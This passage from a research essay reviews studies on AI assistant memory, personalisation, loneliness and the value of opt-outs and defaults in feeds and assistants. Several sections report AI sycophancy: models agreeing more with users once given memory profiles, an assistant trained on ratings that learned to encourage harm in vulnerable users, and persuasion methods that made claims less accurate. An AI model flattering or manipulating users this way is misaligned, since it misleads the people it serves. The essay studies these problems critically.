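Smaller studies suggest that people's reaction to memory depends on how the assistant uses it. *Comparing How a Chatbot References User Utterances from Previous Chatting Sessions* (Cox, Lee and Ooi, 2023) had 169 people talk about flossing with a chatbot over three weeks. Quoting people's earlier words back to them raised privacy concerns. In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025), people who began with an emotional topic were more comfortable opening up to a chatbot that presented itself as a forgetful stranger. Those who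 began with factual topics had more enjoyment with the chatbot that remembered them, and were keener to continue. *MEM-STRESS* (2026) describes a stress-management chatbot that remembered data from a wearable device. Its users wrote more about their bodies than a control group, but no more about their emotions. Some people in the control group wished their chatbot had a memory too.

#### Comfort with human advice

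At the end of the week, people were more comfortable asking an AI chatbot for advice than asking acquaintances, friends or experts. Comfort with human advice had fallen in the memory group and in the group without personalisation, but held steady for friends and experts in the survey-profile group. Among the preregistered outcomes, the result for experts is the only effect of personalisation that remained significant after correction, and it favours personalisation. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that an assistant drawing on a large file of facts seems more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a friend, but they did not test this explanation.

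The growth in closeness and the fall in comfort with human advice are also hard to attribute to the assistant. Every participant used an assistant, so the trial can't show how a week of thinking about relationships would have changed people without one. The topics became more personal during the week, which could explain some of the growth in closeness.

#### An effect before there was any memory

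On the first day, the memory group was already less willing to act on the assistant's advice, although the assistant had nothing to remember yet. This may be because both personalised versions had extra instructions on how to tailor their answers, which the researchers mention as a possible cause. The published prompt for those versions also told the assistant to match the user's emotional intensity, which the published control prompt did not, so even this trial did not completely isolate the effect of memory. The researchers also suggest that people may resist an assistant that seems to know them too soon, but that can't explain this group's result.

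The assistant was also cautious. The team instructed it to help people work towards a clear outcome on an assigned topic and, after a pilot, added a warning against heightening their emotions. Nobody had trained or instructed it to bring people back. Five days is also a short time. In the month-long trial of warm and cold assistants described earlier, memory did not change people's emotional or social health, but Akbulut and colleagues report that it led them to see the assistant more as a friend than as a tool.

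### Does knowing someone help to persuade or please them?

Knowing more about a person made language models only slightly more persuasive in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 76,977 UK adults each talked to a model that was trying to change their mind about a political issue. With a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible, the models moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. Personal information added 0.43 points on average (interval 0.22 to 0.64), and never more than 1 point under any method. The information included the person's initial view and their reasons for it, and for some methods also their age, gender and politics.

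Telling the models to pack the conversation with facts added 2.3 points, and training a small and a large open model to choose persuasive replies added about the same on average. Both methods also made the models' claims less accurate. A company that wanted to influence its users would have gained far more from changing the model's goal than from giving it information about each user. But these were single conversations about politics, averaging nine minutes, and an assistant with months of notes on someone's worries would have much more information than their age and their opinion on taxes.

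People don't necessarily prefer an assistant that has information about them, either. In *PRISM-X* (2026), Kirk, Liu and colleagues invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated AI answers two years earlier. (Hannah Rose Kirk also led the trial of warm assistants.) Each person talked to four versions of Meta's Llama model without knowing which was which, and chose the best first response.

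| Version | Chosen as best first response | Rating, compared with the unmodified model (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the individual's own past ratings | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Tuned to everyone's pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Unmodified | 22.0% | – |
| Given a description of the user in its prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

The last version works much like an assistant with stored notes, and people liked it less than a model with no information about them. This seems to be largely because its answers were shorter, since using this version had no significant effect on people's choices after controlling for length. Tuning to the individual was only about 1.5 points better than tuning to the whole group.

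Both tuned models were also more sycophantic than the other two models, by 0.5 points on a ten-point scale, and behaved more like a friend, by 0.6 points. People rated answers with these traits higher, but specificity mattered more. Based on the published estimates, greater specificity would account for about 2.2 points of the tuned models' lead of roughly 7 points, and sycophancy for about 1.1. This is a rough calculation from correlations, but it suggests that people preferred the tuned models mostly because their answers were better, though those answers were also somewhat more flattering.

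Participants also found it more acceptable for an assistant to learn from ratings and stated preferences (74 out of 100) than from inferences about them (53). Unfortunately, the sycophantic models had learned from ratings.

### Agreeing with what the user said last month

Memory could also harm people by making the assistant's answers worse without changing how people feel about the assistant. Suppose a person once told their assistant that rent control always fails, and months later asks for a neutral summary of housing policy. If the old remark biases the summary, the assistant is being sycophantic about an opinion that the person hasn't mentioned in this conversation and may no longer hold. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) and *PersistBench* (2026), two tests of assistants with memory, call this memory-induced sycophancy. It is harder to notice than ordinary sycophancy because nothing on the screen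 shows where the bias came from.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) looked for a related effect using real people's chat histories. Over two weeks, 38 students at US colleges each asked a chatbot about 90 of their ordinary questions. The researchers then gave five models ten personal disputes adapted from Reddit, where users had blamed the poster in every case. They compared the models' answers with no context, with a student's full history, and with a short memory profile drawn from that history.

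| Model | Found no fault with the user, no context | Change with full history (percentage points) | Change with memory profile (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

In the first three models, the profile had a much larger effect than the history it summarised, although it can't have contained more information. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues think this instruction may matter more than the facts. As on the first day of the DeepMind trial, the problem is that a model instructed to tailor its advice may respond by being nicer to the user.

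The content of a profile also matters, according to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026). The Meta team wrote 3,298 messages from invented users, each containing a claim, and counted how often assistants agreed with claims they should have questioned. Placing a profile of the user just before the message raised such agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so profile-like text alone is not enough to cause the rise. The effect was smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the message.

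In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) tested nine models and found that personalised answers were more emotionally validating. But when the models gave personal advice, a description of the user made them more likely to challenge how the user had framed the problem. In debates, personalisation made them more open to the user's position. In a longer test of one model, the model abandoned its own position more often when the other side argued from personal experience.

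Kelley and Riedl attribute the difference to whether the model is acting as an adviser or a peer. That may be right, but they also assigned the descriptions at random, so a question about a career might be paired with the personality of someone unconnected to it. Their tests of advice therefore resemble the Meta team's tests with mismatched profiles more than they resemble an assistant remembering what the user said about the same job last week.

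None of these studies measured what happened to users. The Meta team also designed its messages to invite agreement, so the 7 points measure how easily profiles can sway models, not how often this happens in ordinary use. The rise varied by model, from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. This variation and the lack of change in GPT 5.1 suggest that developers can largely prevent the problem if they test for it.

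### Two weeks without an assistant

Everyone in these experiments on people had an assistant. To find out what sustained use does, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, used the design of the social media deactivation trials. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen, and paid them to do so. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses for assistant services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

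Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group (interval about 0.01 to 0.19). People in the fourteen-day group also met others in person more often (0.18 SD) and felt better supported (0.10 SD). The difference in daily social contact widened over the two weeks. Time spent working did not change detectably.

This is surprising because few participants used ChatGPT for company. About 84% said they used it most often for productivity, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3% of the topics in their conversations. Zhao and colleagues think the assistant had been replacing small requests for help that also provided company, such as asking a relative for a recipe or a colleague for ideas. About 8% of the fourteen-day group described turning to people for this kind of help, while 42% noticed little or no change in their social lives. The explanation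 could be right even if most people didn't notice the effect, but the trial supports it less firmly than it supports the fall in loneliness.

Two weeks after the trial, the estimated improvement in emotional state from giving up an assistant was 0.08 SD, which a sample of this size can't distinguish from zero. Giving up Facebook improved people's mood by 0.06 SD, so this result doesn't show that giving up an assistant does less for mood.

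The result on loneliness needs a replication too. It only just reached statistical significance, and 86% of the fourteen-day group completed the final survey compared with 74% of the one-day group. This may be because the first group could earn $80 for complying and the second less than $6. Adjusting for who dropped out gave similar estimates. Participants also knew what they had given up, and may have made an effort to see friends because they were in a study.

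Two weeks after the trial, the fourteen-day group was still 0.16 SD less lonely than the other group, among the 442 people who answered. Its members also said they were using AI less, but the usage records that some participants shared did not show a clear difference.

#### The OpenAI and MIT trial

Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended topics.

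The assigned conditions had small effects. After adjusting for time spent, people who used either voice ended up less lonely than people who typed, by 0.03 to 0.04 points on a four-point scale, or about 0.05 SD. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those assigned open-ended ones, but less dependent on the chatbot.

People who spent longer with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less and depended on it more. This result attracted more concern, though the researchers did not assign the amount of use. They allowed for how lonely people were at the start, but someone whose relationship ended in the second week might both feel lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more. Loneliness fell very slightly across the whole sample. The study had no group without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues can't say whether the chatbot or the time of year caused the fall.

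*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, for about a year. It linked sustained companionship to less contact with people and, through that, to lower wellbeing. The study has the same difficulty, and only 439 of its 1,182 participants answered the second survey.

The deactivation trial is better evidence that use itself can increase loneliness, because it chose at random who stopped. People who spent more time with AI each day did not benefit more from the break, which complicates the idea that heavy use is the problem. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did benefit more. This could be because older accounts may hold more memories, or because long-standing users have had more time to lose the habit of asking other people. The trial removed the assistant's memory, manner and convenience all at once, so its results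 can't separate these explanations.

### Memory combined with training for approval

On this evidence, memory by itself does not make people feel much closer to an assistant within a week, and there is no sign that it harms their emotional health within a month. It may lead people to share more personal details, and it makes some models more agreeable. The trials do not show how memory affects users when an assistant's training rewards it for using what it remembers to win approval.

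An example shows why this could be very different. Suppose an assistant agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time. One user in ten likes to hear agreement and prefers the agreeing answer in 80% of comparisons, while the others prefer it in only 40%. The company may then train the assistant on these preferences, using the formula that Shapira and colleagues give for training on ratings, with β at 2. Without memory, the assistant can't tell the two kinds of user apart, and has to learn from the pooled preference of 44%. (The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that memory reveals which kind of user is asking.)

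| Assistant | Agrees with the one in ten | Agrees with everyone else | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not trained on ratings, with or without memory | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Trained on ratings, no memory | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| Trained on ratings, with memory | 80% | 10% | 17% |

A trial that switched memory on and off in the untrained assistant would correctly find no effect. In the trained assistant, memory would raise agreement with the one in ten users from 13% to 80%, but average agreement across all users would rise by only 4 points. A trial that reported only the average could easily miss the larger increase.

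Something like this happened in the simulation by Williams and colleagues, where an assistant trained on ratings learned to recognise the 2% of users who rewarded harmful encouragement. It identified them from background details within the conversation, and memory could supply such details in every conversation. The example also depends on people differing in how much they reward agreement, which they probably do. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that when users made unjustified moral claims, voters on one public site tended to prefer the more agreeable answer, while paid annotators from five countries slightly preferred the less agreeable one.

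Some evidence counts against the worry. *PRISM-X* tested a model tuned to each person's own ratings, which combined personal data with training for approval. People liked it only slightly better than a model tuned to everyone's ratings. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a model to pick the most persuasive reply for each person, and the personal data made it less than a point more persuasive. If knowledge of individuals were easy to exploit, both teams should have seen larger gains.

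But the *PRISM-X* model learned from only about 45 old ratings per person, and its users judged it within an hour or so. A commercial assistant could learn from thousands of messages over several years. *PRISM-X* also measured sycophancy in the two tuned versions together, so the result doesn't show whether the individual version flattered the people who liked flattery most.

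## Do opt-outs protect users?

A company that trains an assistant for approval and also lets it remember people may put some of them at risk, but it can reply that anyone worried can turn memory off. Platforms can say the same about ranked feeds. How much such a setting protects people depends on whether they use it, whether it stays as they left it, whether switching off undoes what has already happened to them, and whether it prevents harms that come through other people's feeds.

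### How many people switch

Nobody seems to have published how many Europeans use the profiling-free feeds that the Digital Services Act requires. DSA Observatory reports that in August 2025 the European Commission, the law's main enforcer, invited bids for research into how often people switch to these feeds, which suggests it did not yet know.

The closest available evidence comes from X. Among the active US users Gauthier and colleagues recruited in July 2023, 76% were using the default ranked "For You" feed and 24% the chronological one. Each feed had its own tab in the app, so this opt-out was probably easier to find than most.

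In YouGov's 2026 survey, 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds, almost twice the share of study participants who were using one on X. Frequent use may explain part of the gap, since two-thirds of the participants used X at least once a day, and only 38% of the heaviest social media users in the YouGov survey preferred chronological order. Many participants who would have preferred a chronological feed presumably never changed the default, but the published results don't show why they had the feed they did.

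Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, argues instead that people think they want feeds without ranking, but that usage data from Instagram's own tests show the opposite, according to Social Media Today. People did spend less time on a chronological feed in the Meta trials, but that doesn't establish that they liked it less.

Other settings give a better idea of what defaults do. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) collected figures on TikTok and Meta from documents in US lawsuits, and *Measuring Risk 2* (Knight-Georgetown Institute, 2026) did the same for Snapchat. The figure for Amazon's Echo speakers comes from Amazon, as reported by KIRO 7. The iPhone figure is second-hand, from an interview with the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang in Project Syndicate.

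| Protective setting | If the user does nothing | Share using it |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok: daily screen-time limit | On | 77–91% |
| TikTok: screen-time breaks | Off | About 1.5% |
| TikTok: sleep reminders | Off | 0.7–1.8% |
| Meta: "Take a Break" reminders | Off | 0.4% of teenagers |
| Snapchat: parental supervision | Off | 0.33% of teenagers |
| Amazon Echo: keeping voice recordings out of the cloud | Off | Under 0.03% |
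| iPhone: refusing to be tracked by apps | The phone asks | 84% |

The TikTok figures are the most useful because they come from one app in one year, January 2024 to January 2025, but they still make the default look somewhat more powerful than it is. People have little reason to turn off a daily limit that only produces a reminder, because the reminder is easy to dismiss, whereas a break interrupts them.

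Low use is also weak evidence that people don't want the help. In TikTok's own research, between 20% and 59% of users wanted more tools for managing their time, but only 37% knew that the existing ones were there. An expert for the plaintiffs counted seven steps to change the settings. Meta could see the problem coming, since it predicted before launching its break reminders that 99% of teenagers would not use them. (Most of these documents reached the public through the people suing the companies, which have not yet had a full chance to present their own evidence.)

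Effort doesn't fully explain why so few people use these controls, though. Instagram's "Not Interested" button takes very little effort to use, yet according to Meta only 0.029% of users used it between November 2023 and April 2024.

Website owners behave similarly. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) examines sites that tell AI companies not to train on their content, and attributes 15% to 78% of these opt-outs to a default set by the owner's service provider. Where a provider offered only an optional switch, few owners used it.

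### The share who switch and what they gain

The average protection from a setting is a simple product:

average protection = share of users who switch × average benefit to a switcher

Suppose a feature makes every user worse off by 0.10 SD, a figure chosen only for illustration, and turning it off removes the whole harm. At the uptake rates above, the average user would gain 0.0015 SD if 1.5% of people turned it off, as with TikTok's breaks, 0.024 SD if 24% did, as with X's chronological feed, and 0.084 SD if 84% did, as with the iPhone prompt.

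High uptake helps little if a tool has only a small effect on each user. TikTok's managers would accept screen-time tools that cut use by up to 5% among minors and excessive users, and they tracked the tools to make sure they stayed within such limits. In the company's tests, the tools cut minors' use by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends, a small change for a teenager who spends four hours a day on the app.

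The benefit of an opt-out also depends on who uses it. Suppose instead that the feature harms one user in ten by 0.50 SD and doesn't affect the rest, so the average harm is 0.05 SD. If 5% of users switch it off and all of them are from the harmed group, the opt-out removes half of the total harm. If the 5% are a random sample of users, it removes only a twentieth. A setting that few people use can therefore still be valuable if they are the people who need it.

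Opt-outs may not protect the users who see the most toxic content. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers removed personalisation from randomly chosen users' feeds. The users who had been seeing the most toxic content reacted most strongly, viewing 23% fewer posts, and they reported spending more time on other platforms. This suggests that the feed had been showing them what they wanted. Such users seem unlikely to turn personalisation off, and if somebody else turned it off for them, they might look for similar content elsewhere. The experiment did not offer an opt-out, so this is an inference about who would use one.

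### Does the setting last?

Before the Dutch courts intervened, Facebook and Instagram put people back on the profiled feed whenever they reopened the app. Someone who opened Instagram ten times a day and remembered to switch feeds on four of those visits would have got roughly 40% of the benefit. Meta now keeps the setting, but only for users in the Netherlands. DSA Observatory reports that the company has taken the case to the country's Supreme Court, and that a win might let it restore the automatic reset that other Europeans still have.

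People may also switch back if opting out makes a platform too inconvenient. Bits of Freedom (2025) complained that users who chose Instagram's other feed lost direct access to their private messages. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, has filed a complaint arguing that YouTube lets people switch off profiled recommendations but offers no real alternative. Neither group reports how many people switched back as a result.

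Amazon went further and withdrew its option. Some Echo owners had been able to have their voice commands processed on the device, so that no recordings went to Amazon. The company ended this on 28 March 2025, saying that Alexa's new AI features relied on its cloud and that hardly anyone used the setting. But The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that the option had only ever worked on three Echo models, so the published figure of 0.03% understates uptake among people who could use it. If one owner in ten had a suitable device, for example, uptake among those owners would have been about 0.3%, which is still very low.

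The people who had opted out could still tell Amazon not to save their recordings after processing them. But according to WashU's *How Alexa is listening*, they would then lose Voice ID, which recognises who is speaking, and much of the assistant's personalisation.

### Does switching off undo what ranking did?

Gauthier and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence on this question because it tested switching feeds in both directions. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned participants recruited by the survey company YouGov to X's ranked feed or its chronological feed for about seven weeks. They worked without X's cooperation and paid people $2.50 for keeping to the assigned feed and completing the final survey. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

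Some participants had been using the chronological feed and others the ranked feed, so the random assignment produced two experiments. Among the 1,206 people who started with the chronological feed, the researchers compared those who switched to the ranked feed with those who stayed. Among the 3,759 who started with the ranked feed, they compared those who switched it off with those who kept it. Asterisks mark effects significant at the 5% level.

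| Outcome (SD) | Switching ranking on | Switching ranking off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14* | −0.06 |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12* | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low wellbeing | +0.03 | +0.01 |

The second row combines questions about policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. For example, 25% of people who switched ranking on considered the investigations unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed with the chronological feed. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that the effects were small by the usual conventions but appeared after only seven weeks.

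Switching ranking off did not move views back. The estimate is fairly precise because the second group was three times as large as the first. The 95% interval, calculated from the published estimate and its p-value, runs from about −0.03 to +0.06 SD, so any shift away from conservative views was at most a quarter as large as the shift that switching on produced. If switching off reversed switching on, the two effects would add up to zero. They add up to 0.14 SD, with an interval from about 0.05 to 0.24, so chance is unlikely to explain the asymmetry.

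#### The accounts people followed

Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation is whom people follow. X's ranking showed people 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations than the chronological feed did. It also favoured conservative posts. People who switched it on began to follow more conservative accounts, particularly those of activists.

These new accounts would stay in a person's chronological feed after ranking was turned off. The researchers checked this and found 60% more posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feeds of people who had been assigned to ranking than in the feeds of people who had never switched. People who turned ranking off did not detectably change the accounts they followed.

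Suppose a user sees an activist's video in X's ranked feed in March, follows the account, and switches to the chronological feed in June. X no longer chooses posts for her, but she still sees everything the activist posts, because the ranked feed influenced which accounts she follows.

The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the asymmetry. The feed comparison uses data from the few hundred people who ran a browser extension at the end of the study. The researchers also didn't randomize whom people followed, so they can't tell how much of the change in opinion came from the new accounts and how much from seven weeks of other posts.

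The effects of a temporary change can also persist inside the recommender system. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* describes a bedtime reminder whose effects outlasted the campaign. Similarly, if a person turns profiling off for a month and then turns it back on, the company may still have its old model of them unless it has deleted it.

#### Different people or a lasting effect?

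People had chosen their own feeds before the experiment, so the asymmetry may partly reflect differences between the people who chose each feed. Those who started with the chronological feed were slightly older, more often white and college-educated, and more likely to use X for news. The results hardly changed when the researchers reweighted each group to resemble the other on such traits. But the researchers acknowledge that the groups could differ in ways they didn't measure, such as a desire for control. People who deliberately avoid ranking might react more strongly when they get it.

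The two explanations have different implications for an opt-out. If ranking has a lasting effect, it had already affected the 76%, and switching it off came too late to help them. If the groups simply differ, ranking may never have had much effect on the 76%, so there was little to undo.

An experiment that turned ranking on and then off for the same people could separate these explanations. Gauthier and colleagues did not do this, so they did not observe whether the effect lasted in the same people after ranking was turned off. That it persists is an inference from two separate groups, although the change in which accounts people followed makes the inference reasonable.

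The direction of the shift is also specific to X in 2023, and another platform's ranking might push people in a different direction or in no particular direction. I think the general point that people take actions with lasting effects while a system is guiding them is more likely to apply elsewhere.

#### What this adds to the arithmetic

The interval for the effect of switching ranking off on wellbeing allows an improvement of at most about 0.03 SD. If X had moved all of the 76% to the chronological feed, average wellbeing among these users would probably have risen by no more than 0.02 SD over seven weeks. On this measure, the people who didn't switch were missing very little, so the low uptake of X's chronological feed hardly matters. That may not hold for other outcomes, or for a feed that removed harmful posts instead of just reordering them.

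### Harms that come from other people's feeds

Opting out of engagement ranking doesn't change what other people see or write. If the ranking makes a man's brother ruder about politics, the brother will be ruder to him at dinner even if the man has opted out.

The clearest examples involve account recommendations. Chapman and Steinberg describe internal documents from 2023 suggesting that Facebook's "People You May Know" feature was recommending minors to potentially suspicious adults, and those adults to minors. According to one internal report, the feature was responsible for 80% of the adult–minor connections that broke Facebook's rules. Meta had announced in 2022 that it would keep minors out of these recommendations.

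A teenager who switched off profiling could avoid seeing suspicious adults in her own recommendations, but Facebook could still recommend her account to them. To prevent that, she would need a different setting that removes her from other people's recommendations, or Facebook would have to change the feature for everyone.

Nobody has measured how much of the total harm from feeds comes through effects on other people. If those effects are as large as in the voting experiment that Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite, where friends accounted for most of the extra votes, an opt-out would leave most of the harm in place. If they are small, a personal setting could deal with nearly all of it.

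### Turning off an assistant's memory

No published figure appears to exist for how many people turn off memory in ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. The closest evidence comes from similar settings in other products. *Users' Activity Logs* (2026), which studies the records that companies such as Google keep of people's online activity, reports that most participants had kept the default settings. The Echo figure is for an assistant, but an older kind, and for a setting that few devices supported. I would guess that at most a few per cent of users turn memory off, but this is an extrapolation from other products.

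The setting may also cover less than people expect. Notebookcheck went through ChatGPT's controls in August 2026 and found that people who want to be thorough have to do several separate things:

- turn off the use of their conversations for training
- delete the memory summary, then turn memory off
- clear out the Library, where uploaded files remain after the user deletes the chat

Even then, ChatGPT may use limited information about a user for safety in rare, high-risk situations, and users cannot turn this off. That exception is reasonable, since a person in danger might be especially unlikely to think of changing a setting. OpenAI may also keep a copy of a temporary chat for up to 30 days. Custom instructions still apply in temporary chats, so a user who once wrote "be encouraging" will keep getting encouragement.

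#### What deletion leaves behind

Dorri and Zwick (2025) point out in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships* that AI systems, unlike people, retain information by default, so someone has to design how they forget. A company can delete a stored note fairly easily, but removing what a model learned in training is much harder.

Switching off an assistant's memory should remove the effects of personalisation from its answers more completely than switching off ranking removes them from a feed. The list of followed accounts still shapes a feed after ranking is off, and an assistant has no equivalent. If a stored profile was making the assistant more agreeable, that effect should therefore stop with the next conversation. I infer this from how memory works, and I know of no trial that has turned memory off for long-standing users and measured the effects on them.

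Effects on the person may last longer. Someone who ended a friendship on an assistant's advice can't restore it by deleting the conversation, and may also have got used to asking the assistant first. At least some effects of use seem reversible, since people in the trial by Zhao and colleagues became less lonely within two weeks of giving up assistants. But they stopped using assistants entirely, whereas a person who turns off only memory can carry on with the same habit, and with a model that the company may have trained to please everyone.

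Deleting a chat can also put the user at a disadvantage in a dispute with the company. Dorri and Zwick imagine a customer who contests a decision, such as a refused loan, while the company cites old conversations that the customer has no record of. If the company keeps its copy for a time after the user deletes theirs, the user has given up evidence without getting the privacy they wanted.

#### What people give up

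A user who turns memory off loses the useful notes along with the harmful ones. Suppose an assistant has noted that a user is allergic to nuts, is a beginner at programming, and once said they were always right in arguments with their sister. Most of the potential harm probably comes from the third note, but a single switch turns off all three, and the user has to explain the first two again each time.

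How much people lose overall by opting out is uncertain. In *PRISM-X*, people preferred a model without a description of them in its prompt to a model with one, which suggests that they may lose little. But those conversations were short, and someone who relies on an assistant for a long project may lose a lot. If the people most at risk have also told the assistant the most, they would have the most to explain again after turning memory off, and so the strongest reason to leave it on. Nobody has tested this, but it would resemble what happened to the heaviest viewers of toxic content when they lost personalisation.

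### Changing the default

An opt-out switch helps people who know about a risk, believe it applies to them and find the setting. Changing the default also covers everyone else. *Who sets the consent signal?* describes a middle option for websites, in which the owner must answer a question when signing up. This prompt reaches nearly everyone and, unlike a default, records an actual decision.

The iPhone figure shows how much a prompt can change, but it probably overstates the effect a prompt would have on assistant memory. Apple asked people whether they wanted apps to track them, and few people would see a benefit in that. An assistant that asked "Shall I remember what you tell me, so you don't have to repeat it?" would presumably get far more agreement. The company writes the question, so it would have considerable influence over the answer.

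The default also matters because switching later may not undo its effects. If Gauthier and colleagues are right about followed accounts, a user who switches from a ranked to a chronological feed keeps the accounts that ranking encouraged them to follow, while a new user who starts with a chronological feed never builds up that list. Similarly, someone who starts using an assistant without memory has no old disclosures to delete and has not got used to being remembered, and can turn memory on once they have some idea of what they want from it. The strength of this analogy depends on how lasting the asymmetry on X was.

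A protective default can make people worse off on average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant's memory feature benefits nine users in ten by 0.05 SD and harms the tenth by 0.30 SD. With memory on for everyone, the average user gains 0.015 SD. Turning it off for everyone would protect the tenth user but lose that gain. If a prompt led half of the harmed users to decline and everyone else to accept, the average gain would double to 0.030 SD. So when a feature helps many people a little and harms a few a lot, helping those few recognise that it harms them can do more good than changing the default for everyone. If the harm were 0.60 SD instead, leaving memory on for everyone would make the average user worse off by 0.015 SD, and turning it off for everyone would be better.

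A default can also protect people from some harms that their own opt-out can't prevent. Cheng and colleagues found that people who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic assistant became less willing to repair the relationship. The other person in the conflict can't prevent this by turning off memory on their own assistant, or by not using one at all. If memory were off by default, most of the people they quarrel with would be using assistants that had no record of past grievances. The default would not help when an assistant is sycophantic without memory, as the ones in that experiment were.

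## What else could an assistant be optimised for, and how could it be tested?

A company that has trained its assistant to win approval can't change that by turning memory off. It has to train the assistant for something else, or at least check it against another measure before release. Feed companies have tried alternatives including surveys after use, stated preferences and long-run retention, and a few services ask people whether they reached a goal of their own.

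*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four places where a company can use such a measure: the ranking formula, the decision to launch a feature after a week or two of testing, a team's targets over 6 to 12 months, and the company's headline goals. The paper came out of the platform workshop that Milli and colleagues cite. A measure that is too slow for the ranking formula can still be useful for launch decisions, targets or goals. For example, nobody can tell from one reply whether it will make a user lonelier months later, but a company can refuse to release a version of an assistant whose test users became lonelier.

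### Surveys after use

A company can use survey answers as a training signal, much as it uses clicks. It asks a random sample of users a question, trains a model to predict how everyone else would answer, and adds the prediction to the ranking score. On Facebook Reels, a feed of short videos, Meta asks how well a video matches the viewer's interests. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that when the company's old rules labelled a video a match, viewers agreed 48.3% of the time. The survey-based model raised this to 63.2%. In a test with over 10 million users, high ratings rose 5.4%, low ratings fell 6.8% and engagement rose 5.2%.

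The Chinese video platform Kuaishou asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" on about 0.5% of views. Fewer than 2% of those questions get an answer, so the company collects at most one answer per 10,000 views. In *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) explain how they keep clicks, which are far more common, from outweighing these answers. They train a small, separate part of the model on the answers alone, then push the main ranking toward its predictions. In week-long tests on two parts of the platform, "satisfied" answers rose by 0.5% and 0.9%, and time in the app rose by 0.3% and 0.4%.

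Satisfaction and engagement therefore rose together at both companies. This is encouraging, but companies have little reason to publish a signal that pleased users and reduced viewing time. Kuaishou's check on its question also favours agreement between satisfaction and engagement. The team confirmed that people who answered "satisfied" watched and liked the video more than usual. This is a sensible test of whether the answers mean anything, but a question whose answers always matched engagement would also pass, and it would add no information beyond engagement. Kuaishou also asks only people who have watched for at least seven seconds or half the video, so it misses those who leave at once. Li and colleagues even count watch time and likes among their "user satisfaction metrics", as does *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026), a later paper that uses their model as a baseline.

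Companies also choose the wording of survey questions. Cunningham and colleagues report that people answer "Does this post make you angry?" quite differently from "Do you think this post would make people angry?" A company can try out wordings until it finds an innocuous question it can use to justify a change it already wanted. According to former employees, Facebook chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its measures of misinformation.

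A company could improve on the thumbs-up by asking users a week later whether they are glad they followed the assistant's advice. By then they will know whether the code ran or the recipe worked. The delay helps less with advice about a quarrel. If the assistant persuaded a user that they were in the right, they may still think so a week later, especially if they never heard the other person's side.

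### Stated preferences

People can also say what they want through buttons and settings. When Meta gave Facebook users "Show More" and "Show Less" buttons, it found that some people liked a post and then asked to see fewer posts like it. In a 2022 analysis that Cunningham and colleagues describe, Facebook trained a model to predict when someone would dismiss a post, and used the predictions in ranking. Users' ratings of whether posts were worth their time rose by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%.

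On most platforms only a few per cent of users use such controls, although one platform increased participation as much as tenfold by making them more prominent. People's settings also depend on the default. According to an internal Meta document, 0.72% of people hid the like counts on posts when they had to turn this setting on, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default. Neither figure reliably measures how many people dislike like counts.

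Some users game these controls by reporting posts they disagree with so that other people see less of them, and some platforms limit how much any one user's reports count. If a company trains one shared model on everyone's ratings, an organised group could manipulate the assistant in the same way by giving low ratings to its answers on a disputed subject. Sincere preferences can also stop serving a user's welfare. A person who told an assistant to "be encouraging" at the start of a diet may need something else once the diet becomes dangerous.

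### Long-run retention

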